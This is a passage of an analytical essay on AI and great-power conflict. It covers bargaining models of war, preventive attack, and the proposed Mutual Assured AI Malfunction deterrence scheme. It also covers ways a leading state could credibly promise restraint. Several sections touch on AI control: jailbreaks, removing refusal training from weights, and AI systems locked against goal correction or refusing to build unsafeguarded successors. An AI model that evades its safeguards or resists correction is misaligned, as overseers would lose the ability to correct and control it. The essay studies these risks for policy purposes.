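M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides can secure by fighting, B is the value of everything still to be divided, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much both sides value the next round compared with this one. The left side of the condition is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. If we set δ at 1 in the example, the shift is 465 − 290 = 175 and the saving is 600 − 580 = 20, so there is war.

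The speed of the shift matters more than where it ends. Suppose the rising side still reaches 95 percent, but gains nine percentage points a round. It can then keep the peace with these payments:

| Round | Rising side's chance of winning a war | Share paid to the declining side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95 |
| 2 | 59% | 77 |
| 3 | 68% | 59 |
| 4 | 77% | 41 |
| 5 | 86% | 18 |
| 6 | 95% | 0 |

The payments total 290, which equals what the declining side could get by fighting at the start, so a little extra would make peace strictly better for it. No outsider has to enforce them, because in every round the declining side is still strong enough to make the rising side pay. But if the shift comes all at once in the second round, the two can avoid war only if the rising side's chances stay at or below about 60 percent, or 64 percent if it offers as much as it credibly can.

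Power can also shift when striking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two equal states are dividing something worth 100, and each has a 65 percent chance of winning it all if it attacks first and a 35 percent chance if the other does. If fighting leaves each 10 worse off, each can expect 55 from striking first, and no split of 100 gives both that much. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because a state that waits gives the advantage to its rival.

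Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to make war certain. He finds that even in July 1914, European leaders did not think that one side would always want to attack. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of workable deals, which makes mistakes caused by private information more likely to lead to war. AI-enabled cyberattacks could have this effect if they worked best against an unprepared enemy.

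### A promise that no one could enforce

States usually keep agreements because a country that breaks a treaty may lose trade, allies and the trust it needs for its next one. These penalties are imperfect, but they work because other countries have some power over the one that cheats.

A decisive strategic advantage would remove a state's usual reasons for keeping its promises. If the United States got superintelligence and could disarm any opponent, it would not need China's trade or anyone's trust, and neither China nor a coalition could punish it for breaking its word. China's leaders might be happy to let the United States have superintelligence in return for guaranteed independence and a share of the new wealth, since that would be far better than risking nuclear war. But they would know before signing that they would have no way to enforce the guarantee.

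The rising side could offer more up front, but a country within months of superintelligence can hand over only what it already has, which may be very little compared with what it would control later. This is the one-round jump in the example, with much more at stake. Repeated dealings would not help either because, as Fearon notes, a state cannot retaliate in kind against cheating if it may not survive the first round.

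The argument depends on the forecast of how quickly AI will shift power. If AI shifted power as gradually as industrialisation did, rivals could keep renegotiating, as in the table. If it improved so quickly that a few months' lead decided everything, ordinary treaties would be nearly worthless when countries most needed them. The remedies are to slow the shift or to find something, perhaps including the AI systems themselves, that would hold the winner to a bargain.

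Philip Root's game-theory study for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), reaches a similar result. Cooperation brings the highest payoffs in the model, but each side does best to sabotage the other if it expects to be sabotaged itself. Root then adds risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

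### Can rivals divide the prize?

Fearon's third explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. In 1870, for example, France and Prussia fell out over who should be king of Spain, a position only one candidate could hold. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his explanations, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia bosses have also used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting.

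Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two states that want the same indivisible object could draw lots, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. They don't because the loser may refuse to accept the result.

Rivals could divide most of the benefits of AI, including income, computing power, medical discoveries and rights to resources in space. Supremacy is much harder to share, because only one state can dictate to all the others. Washington and Beijing could in principle toss a coin for it, but the loser would have a strong reason to start a war before the winner gained supremacy. So they would have to bargain over the benefits of AI while preventing either from gaining supremacy.

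### Why preventive war may still be unlikely

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. The model explains why a state might want such a war, but its leaders must also be confident enough in the forecast to act on it.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept both conclusions.

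Powell's model helps explain the second finding. The only state with AGI is at the height of its power and expects to lose ground as others catch up, so it is the declining side even though it is the strongest. It may also have the best weapons for an attack. A state that is behind would have to attack a rival that may already be too strong. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study finds the danger greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. So far neither Washington nor Beijing has acted as if it were sure of all four.

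In the closest precedent, the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. This is only moderately reassuring, because the idea of attacking did not go away. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. A state that can deter its rival may still be tempted to attack if deterrence is expensive enough. An endless AI race would strain a country less than an endless nuclear race, because data centres can also earn money.

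A government considering an attack would also have trouble deciding when to launch it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because "there's no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". A missile base becomes operational on a particular day, whereas AI improves with every training run and changes as people use it. Leaders who wait for clearer proof may miss their chance to attack.

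*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of a RAND paper, says that uncertainty about who is ahead may either increase the pressure to act before it is too late or discourage leaders from taking huge risks over a threat that may not be real. Caution seems more likely while AI progress looks gradual. It would be harder to sustain if one country visibly pulled ahead, or if its leaders began to talk as though it had.

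*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses a broader objection by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that the biggest and fastest shifts in power usually come from deliberate decisions, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme. A rival that can see the programme can threaten to attack, and the threat may be enough to stop it. War is therefore likely mainly when the investment is hard to observe. Large data centres are easy to see, so a state might deter a rival from building one to seek dominance. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed deterrence scheme. But a better algorithm running in an existing data centre is much harder to detect.

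Nuclear weapons also make preventive war less attractive. In the six-round example, if war did the declining side more than 200 in damage instead of 10, it would do better to accept its decline. Almost any government would surely put the damage from a full nuclear war above that. But a government might hope that a smaller attack would not lead to one. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, and no nuclear war followed. However, those were a company's facilities in third countries. A Chinese attack on the main American AI laboratories, or an American attack on China's, would be far more likely to escalate.

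### How smaller wars could draw in the great powers

The United States and China could also stumble into a war that at first had little to do with AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving lesser powers, which researchers on AI and war have mostly ignored. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

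Great powers may support opposite sides of a conflict and then find it hard to withdraw. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan, with Russian and American naval forces operating nearby. During the Cold War, no proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, and that relied on direct communication and having hours to decide. It also helped that patrons could deny responsibility for what their clients did. AI could shorten the time for decisions, and autonomous weapons could make it harder for a patron to disown or restrain the side it arms.

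Smaller wars can also damage relations between great powers without drawing them in directly. Fabricated videos and reports may make governments doubt what they hear in a crisis, and a country that changes patrons can alarm the one it leaves. Militaries also use such wars to test AI, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn from recent fighting. Kempkey and colleagues expect this to speed up the arms race. But battlefield tests also show what weapons can really do, which could reduce the private information that makes bargains fail.

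The paper treats the risk of direct escalation as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often the powers fail to defuse it. It assesses whether AI is likely to raise or lower each factor, but does not estimate the total risk. Some invented numbers show why the last factor deserves the most attention. If great powers take opposite sides in 20 percent of smaller wars, 10 percent of those become dangerous crises, and diplomats defuse 95 percent of them, then one smaller war in 1,000 leads to a great-power war. If AI left diplomats with less time and worse information, so that they defused only 90 percent, the risk would double.

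## Would threats of sabotage stop any one power from taking over?

A state that fears domination by a rival could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project, hoping to deter it from starting the dangerous part. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

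### What the proposal says

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not its builder kept control of it. They predict that rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, and recommend that governments organise these threats so that nobody attacks by mistake.

A worried state would first spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then attack it openly with cyberweapons. It would fire missiles at data centres or threaten wider hostilities only if all this failed. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

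To keep the standoff stable, governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and eventually let inspectors in. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

The threat of sabotage would also come from countries behind the runner-up. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* points out that Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first and would have reason to sabotage an American project. A deal between Washington and Beijing would therefore not end the danger of sabotage if Moscow thought the two were going to dominate Russia together.

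### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence lets a rival own weapons and threatens to punish their use. MAIM would stop a rival from getting the weapon at all. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The most detailed comparison with MAD comes from Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and most of the differences they find count against MAIM:

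| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems to aim at dominance |
| Purpose of the response | To punish | To prevent |
| Visibility of the trigger | Sensors can see missiles in flight | Satellites can see data centres but not what the AI can do |
| Identity of the attacker | Usually clear | Often uncertain |
| What keeps it stable | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to attack |
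| Effect of the response | Near-certain destruction of cities | A delay of unknown length |
| Loss of control | A warhead cannot launch itself | An AI might act on its own |
| Shared understanding | Decades of practice | Very little |

Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful. They note that MAD kept the peace even when its assumptions did not fully hold, and that MAIM does not need retaliation or a known attacker, because the risk of sabotage can deter no matter who would carry it out. That is a fair answer to several rows of the table, but if MAIM works so differently from MAD, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that it would succeed.

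They also argue that early, limited attacks would warn a rival that it had crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their point about attribution. Engineers may blame a failed training run on a software bug, and an anonymous attack does not show the rival whose line it has crossed or what would satisfy the attacker.

### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

MAIM works only if states can tell when a rival is making a bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies who count chips may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less hardware than leading American models. A state that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service might also look as if it were racing towards superintelligence. Closer spying would help,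 but a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it too, which adds to tension between rivals.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Inspecting AI is harder because no comparable instrument can show how dangerous an AI system is.

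When real bids for dominance are rare, even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of making a bid in any year. If spies detect 90 percent of real bids and mistake ordinary work for a bid in 5 percent of years without one, about 73 percent of their alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. A government with no sabotage doctrine could indeed panic too, but one with attack plans ready is more likely to act on a false alarm. MAIM's best safeguard against this is gradual escalation, because the first response to an alarm could be a question or a demand for inspection.

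The red line is also blurry. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from today's research, in which AI assists people, but laboratories can move gradually from assisted research to a recursion. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, because a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. METR found at Anthropic in November 2026 that AI had sped up progress considerably but people still directed the work, which fits this pattern.

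Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no enemy has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia is wary of NATO airspace although nobody has said exactly which intrusions would get an aircraft shot down. But an AI company has much more reason than Russia to find out where the line is, because every bit of research it automates may improve its products, while Russia gains little from one more flight.

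David Abecassis's essay *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests drawing the line much earlier. States could limit advanced chip production or the computing power in one place, both of which are easier to monitor than research. This would delay many of AI's benefits, and governments would have to restrain a large industry before it had done anything obviously threatening.

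Drawing the line early would also leave more time to act. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Delaney points out that the speed has to fall within a middle range for the threat to work. China would notice too late if progress were too fast, but if it were too slow, China could keep up and would have nothing to sabotage.

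### Could sabotage stop a project?

Sabotage could slow an AI project down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney think developers could eventually spread training across many sites or move it into fortified ones. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, that would take time and money, and a project that had to hide would fall behind one that did not.

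Abecassis doubts that an attack could do more than delay an AI project. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have hit.

A delay might still be enough to prevent dominance. Suppose a project's computing power doubles every year and its progress depends on that power. Losing 11 percent of its computing power would set the project back two months, losing half would set it back a year, and losing 90 percent would set it back more than three years. A rival six months behind could erase the gap by destroying about 30 percent of the leader's computing power. But if the leader retaliated by destroying 30 percent of the rival's, both would be slower and the six-month gap would return.

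A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defending MAIM treats stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming attack, because theft narrows the gap in capabilities.

Whether a threatened delay would deter anyone is a separate matter. Let G be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds and L what it loses if sabotage stops the bid, both compared with holding back. If s is the probability that sabotage works, and the state simply weighs gains against losses, it does better to hold back only when

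s > G / (G + L)

If G is 100 and L is 5, sabotage has to work more than 95 percent of the time. If a failed bid also led to a wider conflict that raised L to 100, sabotage would have to work only more than 50 percent of the time. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to threaten more than the AI project itself. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that the action isn't worth taking even if it succeeds. Denial is usually more stable, but sabotage alone may not make failure likely enough to deter a bid.

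Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND go further and argue that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival wreck it. L would then be close to zero, and the state might as well try. This seems too strong, because a state that gave up only recursion could keep its data centres and go on selling ordinary AI services, and it would lose both in an attack. But that loss might still seem small compared with permanent control of the world.

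### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The RAND researchers' main conclusion is that MAIM would be profoundly destabilising, and Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The threat also gives states a reason to go faster, since a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid attention for a moment of danger that neither could define. The researchers call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

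Hendrycks and Khoja respond that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument may persuade other countries that the sabotage was justified, but it would do little to stop the victim from retaliating.

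According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government planning to disable American data centres would have to take that possibility seriously, even if it thought the United States was bluffing.

The most believable threats under MAIM are thus the ones that would do the least damage. States already spy on each other and carry out cyberattacks, so it is believable that China would secretly interfere with a training run, but that may delay the United States by only a few months. Missile strikes could set it back years, but Beijing would hesitate to fire them at a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on gradual escalation from covert interference to strikes. This gives both governments time to negotiate, but it also gives the leading country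 time to finish building its AI system.

### Restraint or constant sabotage

Nuclear deterrence is close to a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by attacking first. One objection to MAIM is that it is not an equilibrium, because superintelligence could be worth so much that a state would always gamble on getting it. If its value were infinite, no finite loss could deter the attempt unless sabotage was certain to work. But governments do not treat any prize as infinitely valuable. If they did, they would accept nuclear war for the smallest chance of winning it.

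A more serious objection is that sabotage is tempting even when nobody is trying to take over. In the single-round version of Root's model, sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make matters worse. The result about repeated rounds is surprising, because the ability to punish each other later often helps players cooperate.

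Abecassis saw something similar in tabletop exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other secretly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. A few games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Root's model. The standoff might settle into permanent low-level sabotage instead of restraint.

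Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In a standoff over sabotage, Washington might keep building because it expects Beijing to be too frightened to attack, and Beijing might attack because it expects Washington to give way.

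Delaney has tried to estimate the odds, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months.

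His own definitions imply a higher chance of a six-month delay, 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), because he counts the second step as fulfilled only if the attacks have already caused that delay. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the other 17 percent of cases, China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome the RAND researchers fear most. The estimate also leaves out the best case for MAIM, in which the threat works so well that China never has to attack.

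### American policy in 2026

American officials have talked about AI in the way that MAIM's supporters say would provoke sabotage. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that an executive order of November 2025 described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China welcomed it.

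A Chinese planner who believed in MAIM would find plenty here to justify an attack. But Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to expect a sudden, decisive shift in power. *Qiushi*'s warning in November about an intelligence explosion suggests that this may be changing in China.

RAND researchers have proposed policies that would make MAIM harder to maintain. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States keeps up with its rivals and protects its data centres by dispersing, hiding and fortifying them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes putting resilience first, without trying to win the race or slow it down. MAIM's supporters would see a hidden, fortified AI programme as preparation for a bid for dominance.

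The disagreement is mostly about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single moment will justify an attack, and better-protected data centres will make everyone calmer. But if AI that does AI research by itself could turn a lead of months into a decisive one, the same protection would make rivals more afraid. Progress so far has been quick but fairly steady, which supports Mazarr's view, though it is little guide to what would happen once AI took over the research.

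### What the threats could buy

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can build something more stable. It could also lead governments to negotiate, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to accept inspections that prove its projects harmless, and a state that can carry out sabotage has a way to enforce an agreement. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but needs a believable threat to get the inspections.

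Threats of sabotage would probably prevent a takeover only for a limited time, because better AI will help defend AI projects as well as attack them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because governments could deliberately make their projects easier to see and sabotage.

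Choosing to stay vulnerable is risky, however. Delaney lists weaker security against cyberattack among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt, because it would let China see inside American projects and disrupt them without missiles. Weaker security could also let in terrorists and criminals, whom *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping away from advanced AI.

Even if the threats worked perfectly and stopped any one state from taking everything, they would not settle how much computing power each rival may have, who gets the new wealth or who owns resources in space. Nuclear deterrence had the same limitation. It helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, but they still had to negotiate an agreement in 1971 to settle access to West Berlin. Wildeford and Delaney worry that MAIM would lock in the present balance of power, but it might not,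 because a country could pull ahead economically without crossing the red line.

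## Can a leading power credibly promise not to crush its rivals?

A state that threatens to sabotage the leading power's AI project is usually afraid of what the leader would do after winning. The leader could try to remove that fear by promising to leave other countries' governments and territory alone, however strong it became. A rival that believed the promise would have much less reason to attack.

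In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They focus on the hardest case, in which everyone expects AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and ask what Washington could do beforehand to convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use that advantage to end their existence as independent states. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would still build powerful AI but would limit how it used it.

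### Why a pledge is not enough

The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the United Nations Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, but Beijing seems unlikely to rely on either document for its survival.

One reason to doubt such a promise is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. It is a form of the commitment problem Powell described, because other countries could no longer punish a state that had outgrown them. American voters might not punish their president either, since the broken promise was made to an enemy. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by breaking its promise, because it would have to rule as a tyrant instead of being an admired and prosperous example, but they doubt this would be enough to deter it.

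They call the other reason the type shift problem, meaning that leaders change and so do their aims. A Chinese government that fully trusted the current American president would still have to worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power might change this one. Regular talks can help by showing whether American aims are changing, but they cannot show what a future president will want.

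### Four ways to pay for a promise

A promise is easier to believe if it costs something to make or to break. Political scientists distinguish four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands:** the state pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A president who makes a very public pledge risks humiliation by abandoning it.
- **Sunk costs:** the state pays now, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops costs money even if they never fight.
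- **Installment costs:** the state pays later, whatever it does. A country that builds a nuclear base to protect an ally has to keep paying to run it.
- **Reducible costs:** the state pays now but can recover the money by behaving in a particular way. A government that builds bomb shelters gets some of its money's worth back if it goes to war. To signal restraint, the state would have to recover the cost by keeping the peace, like a tenant who gets a deposit back.

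Patell and Guest test each kind in a simple game. The American government is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing from crushing China, or aggressive. China does not know which, and must decide whether to attack before the United States gains its advantage.

Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 10, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive American government. China attacks unless the United States makes a promise that carries a cost of 120. The American payoffs are then:

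| Kind of cost | Aggressive government promises, then dominates | Aggressive government promises and holds back | Restrained government promises and holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunk | −20 | −120 | −120 |
| Installment | −20 | −120 | −120 |
| Reducible | −20 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing to promise brings war and a payoff of −10. With tied hands or a reducible cost, both kinds of government therefore make the promise and keep it. China never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to, because even an aggressive government loses by breaking the promise. The promise is credible only if the penalty is at least as large as the value of domination. If the penalty were 30, an aggressive government would promise, dominate China anyway and get a payoff of 70.

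Sunk and installment costs cannot make the promise credible at any price. At 120, even a restrained government would not promise, because it would lose only 10 in a war. At 5, both kinds of government would promise, and the aggressive one would then dominate China for a net gain of 95. A restrained government will pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one will pay up to 110 because war would also take away its chance to dominate. An aggressive government will therefore pay any price that a restrained one will, so spending a lot of money to look peaceful is poor evidence of peaceful aims.

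An aggressive government reveals itself in one situation. Suppose it worries that holding back will let China catch up, and counts that as a loss of 20. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 120, its payoff is −20 whether it keeps the promise or breaks it, so it would rather refuse to sign and fight, for a payoff of −10. A restrained government would still sign, so China would know which type it faced.

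Outside the model, a penalty of 120 is hard to find. The penalties that hold a government to its promise mostly come from other people's anger, which matters less as the state grows stronger. A reducible cost is a material loss, so Patell and Guest consider it among the more promising options. But a government might value permanent control of the world far more than any deposit it could afford.

### Making domination impossible

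The United States could also try to remove its own ability to dominate, so that its intentions no longer mattered. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It could limit the capabilities of AI systems so that none could design a decisive weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack. Alternatively, it could ensure that a system able to design such a weapon would refuse, even if the president asked.

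Developers cannot yet build AI that would reliably refuse to help a government crush its rivals. Users keep finding ways to make AI systems do what developers meant to prevent, and a government would have far more resources for this than an ordinary user. Removing dangerous abilities is also difficult. They tend to appear as a by-product of general improvement, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately.

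Even if the United States succeeded, China would need proof that the American systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. That might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. American companies would not want inspectors to learn how their models work. An inspection's findings could also go out of date quickly, because anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

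Harmless inventions can have military uses. An AI that refuses to help with weapons might still invent a more sensitive magnetometer for brain scans, which a navy could adapt to look for submarines. A guarantee broad enough to rule this out would also rule out much useful science.

AI systems also help build their successors, so a guarantee that covered only the current model might soon be worthless. One remedy is to make each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. But this remedy would have to work every time. If each new generation had a 95 percent chance of inheriting the guarantee intact, the guarantee would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations.

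Patell and Guest also see a danger if this remedy works. Developers usually want to be able to correct an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and the remedy would deliberately make that harder. Someone could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

### What Washington could do soon

Patell and Guest propose a package of more ordinary measures. They think each would probably be too weak alone but that several together might be enough.

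The package starts with diplomacy. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little, but years of consistent talk about curing diseases rather than winning supremacy would be some evidence of American aims. Talks would also help Washington find out whether a rival was thinking of attacking.

The most distinctive proposal is for the United States to have AI developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Developers would then train their models accordingly. This resembles proposals for AI that obeys treaties. The clause would be a modest signal of restraint even if officials could get around it, especially if changing the document required a public process. The government could also audit its own use of AI and strictly limit access to models without the clause. Special hardware might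 one day stop AI systems from acquiring particular dangerous abilities, but its designers think it could take several years to develop.

Delaney considers a stronger clause, under which the AI would also have to block any attempt to create a new AI without the safeguard. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. Trump's break with Anthropic in February 2026, partly over the company's ban on autonomous weapons, supports his suspicion. A Chinese official who remembered that break would doubt that a sovereignty clause would survive a disagreement with the Pentagon.

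Institutional limits could make it harder for a president to launch a sudden attack. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 without first getting approval from Congress. Patell and Guest suggest a law that would at least require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state.

The wording would need care. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition would not cover a first strike by AI-designed weapons if it involved no soldiers and lasted only an afternoon. Covert operations are another gap, because a president who cites extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders about them and keep the rest of the intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely.

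New weapons designed by AI would probably belong to the Pentagon's Special Access Programs, which protect its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can "waive" normal reporting on such a programme, so that only a few senior people on congressional committees hear about it. Patell and Guest suggest forbidding such waivers for weapons derived from AI and declaring that the United States would use these weapons only in response to aggression. They admit the declaration could backfire by revealing to rivals that such weapons were coming.

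The government could also appoint military and political leaders with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty. But the next president could replace them and cancel most of the other measures almost as quickly. A law is harder to undo, but Congress has failed to pass several war powers bills since 2014.

### Deposits, shields and kill switches

Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms that would bind the United States more tightly. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they are not sure it should.

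The first is escrow, in which the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the deposit could be as large as necessary. But if the United States got the deposit back on a fixed date, escrow would only delay an aggressive government until then. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which could stay abroad permanently while Americans used them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them.

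The right size for the deposit is hard to set. A trillion dollars is roughly 3 percent of America's yearly output now, but would be 0.03 percent if AI made the economy 100 times larger. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips become obsolete, so the United States would also have to keep sending new ones, which might be useful because a sudden stop in deliveries would warn its rivals.

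A dominant United States might take the deposited chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it saw the United States attack another country, so that the United States would have to strike both countries at once. The United States would also have to trust the host not to seize the chips without cause.

Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. An active shield would have to restrain its own government. Permissive action links, the existing locks on nuclear weapons, do not do this because the government holds the codes.

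China would need a way to confirm that the locks worked and that nobody could remove them. Shields would have to make up most of the American arsenal, or an aggressive government could attack with the rest. The hardest part is making the locks impossible to fool. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and China might jam the sensors to keep them locked during a real attack. In negotiations, each side would favour the trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

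A simpler lock might disable a missile when it entered Chinese airspace. The lock would only have to detect the missile's location, which is much easier than working out who started a war. But the missile could not be used to retaliate against China either, so the United States would need other weapons for deterrence, and China would have to worry about those.

Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by disabling important American assets. A switch might, for example, cut the power to military data centres if sensors detected that the United States had attacked first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically if one party reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

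A false alarm would be much more dangerous here than in a sanctions deal. An enemy that forged evidence of an American attack could switch off American defences and then attack. A way to cancel the punishment would make the system safer, but an aggressive government might use it to escape punishment. The United States could also train new AI systems outside the arrangement, as it could under foreclosure guarantees, though a second set would be expensive to build.

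### How much trust would be enough?

Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals are certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it, making restraint credible would take both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic situations, in which rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain such an advantage and whether it will want to use it.

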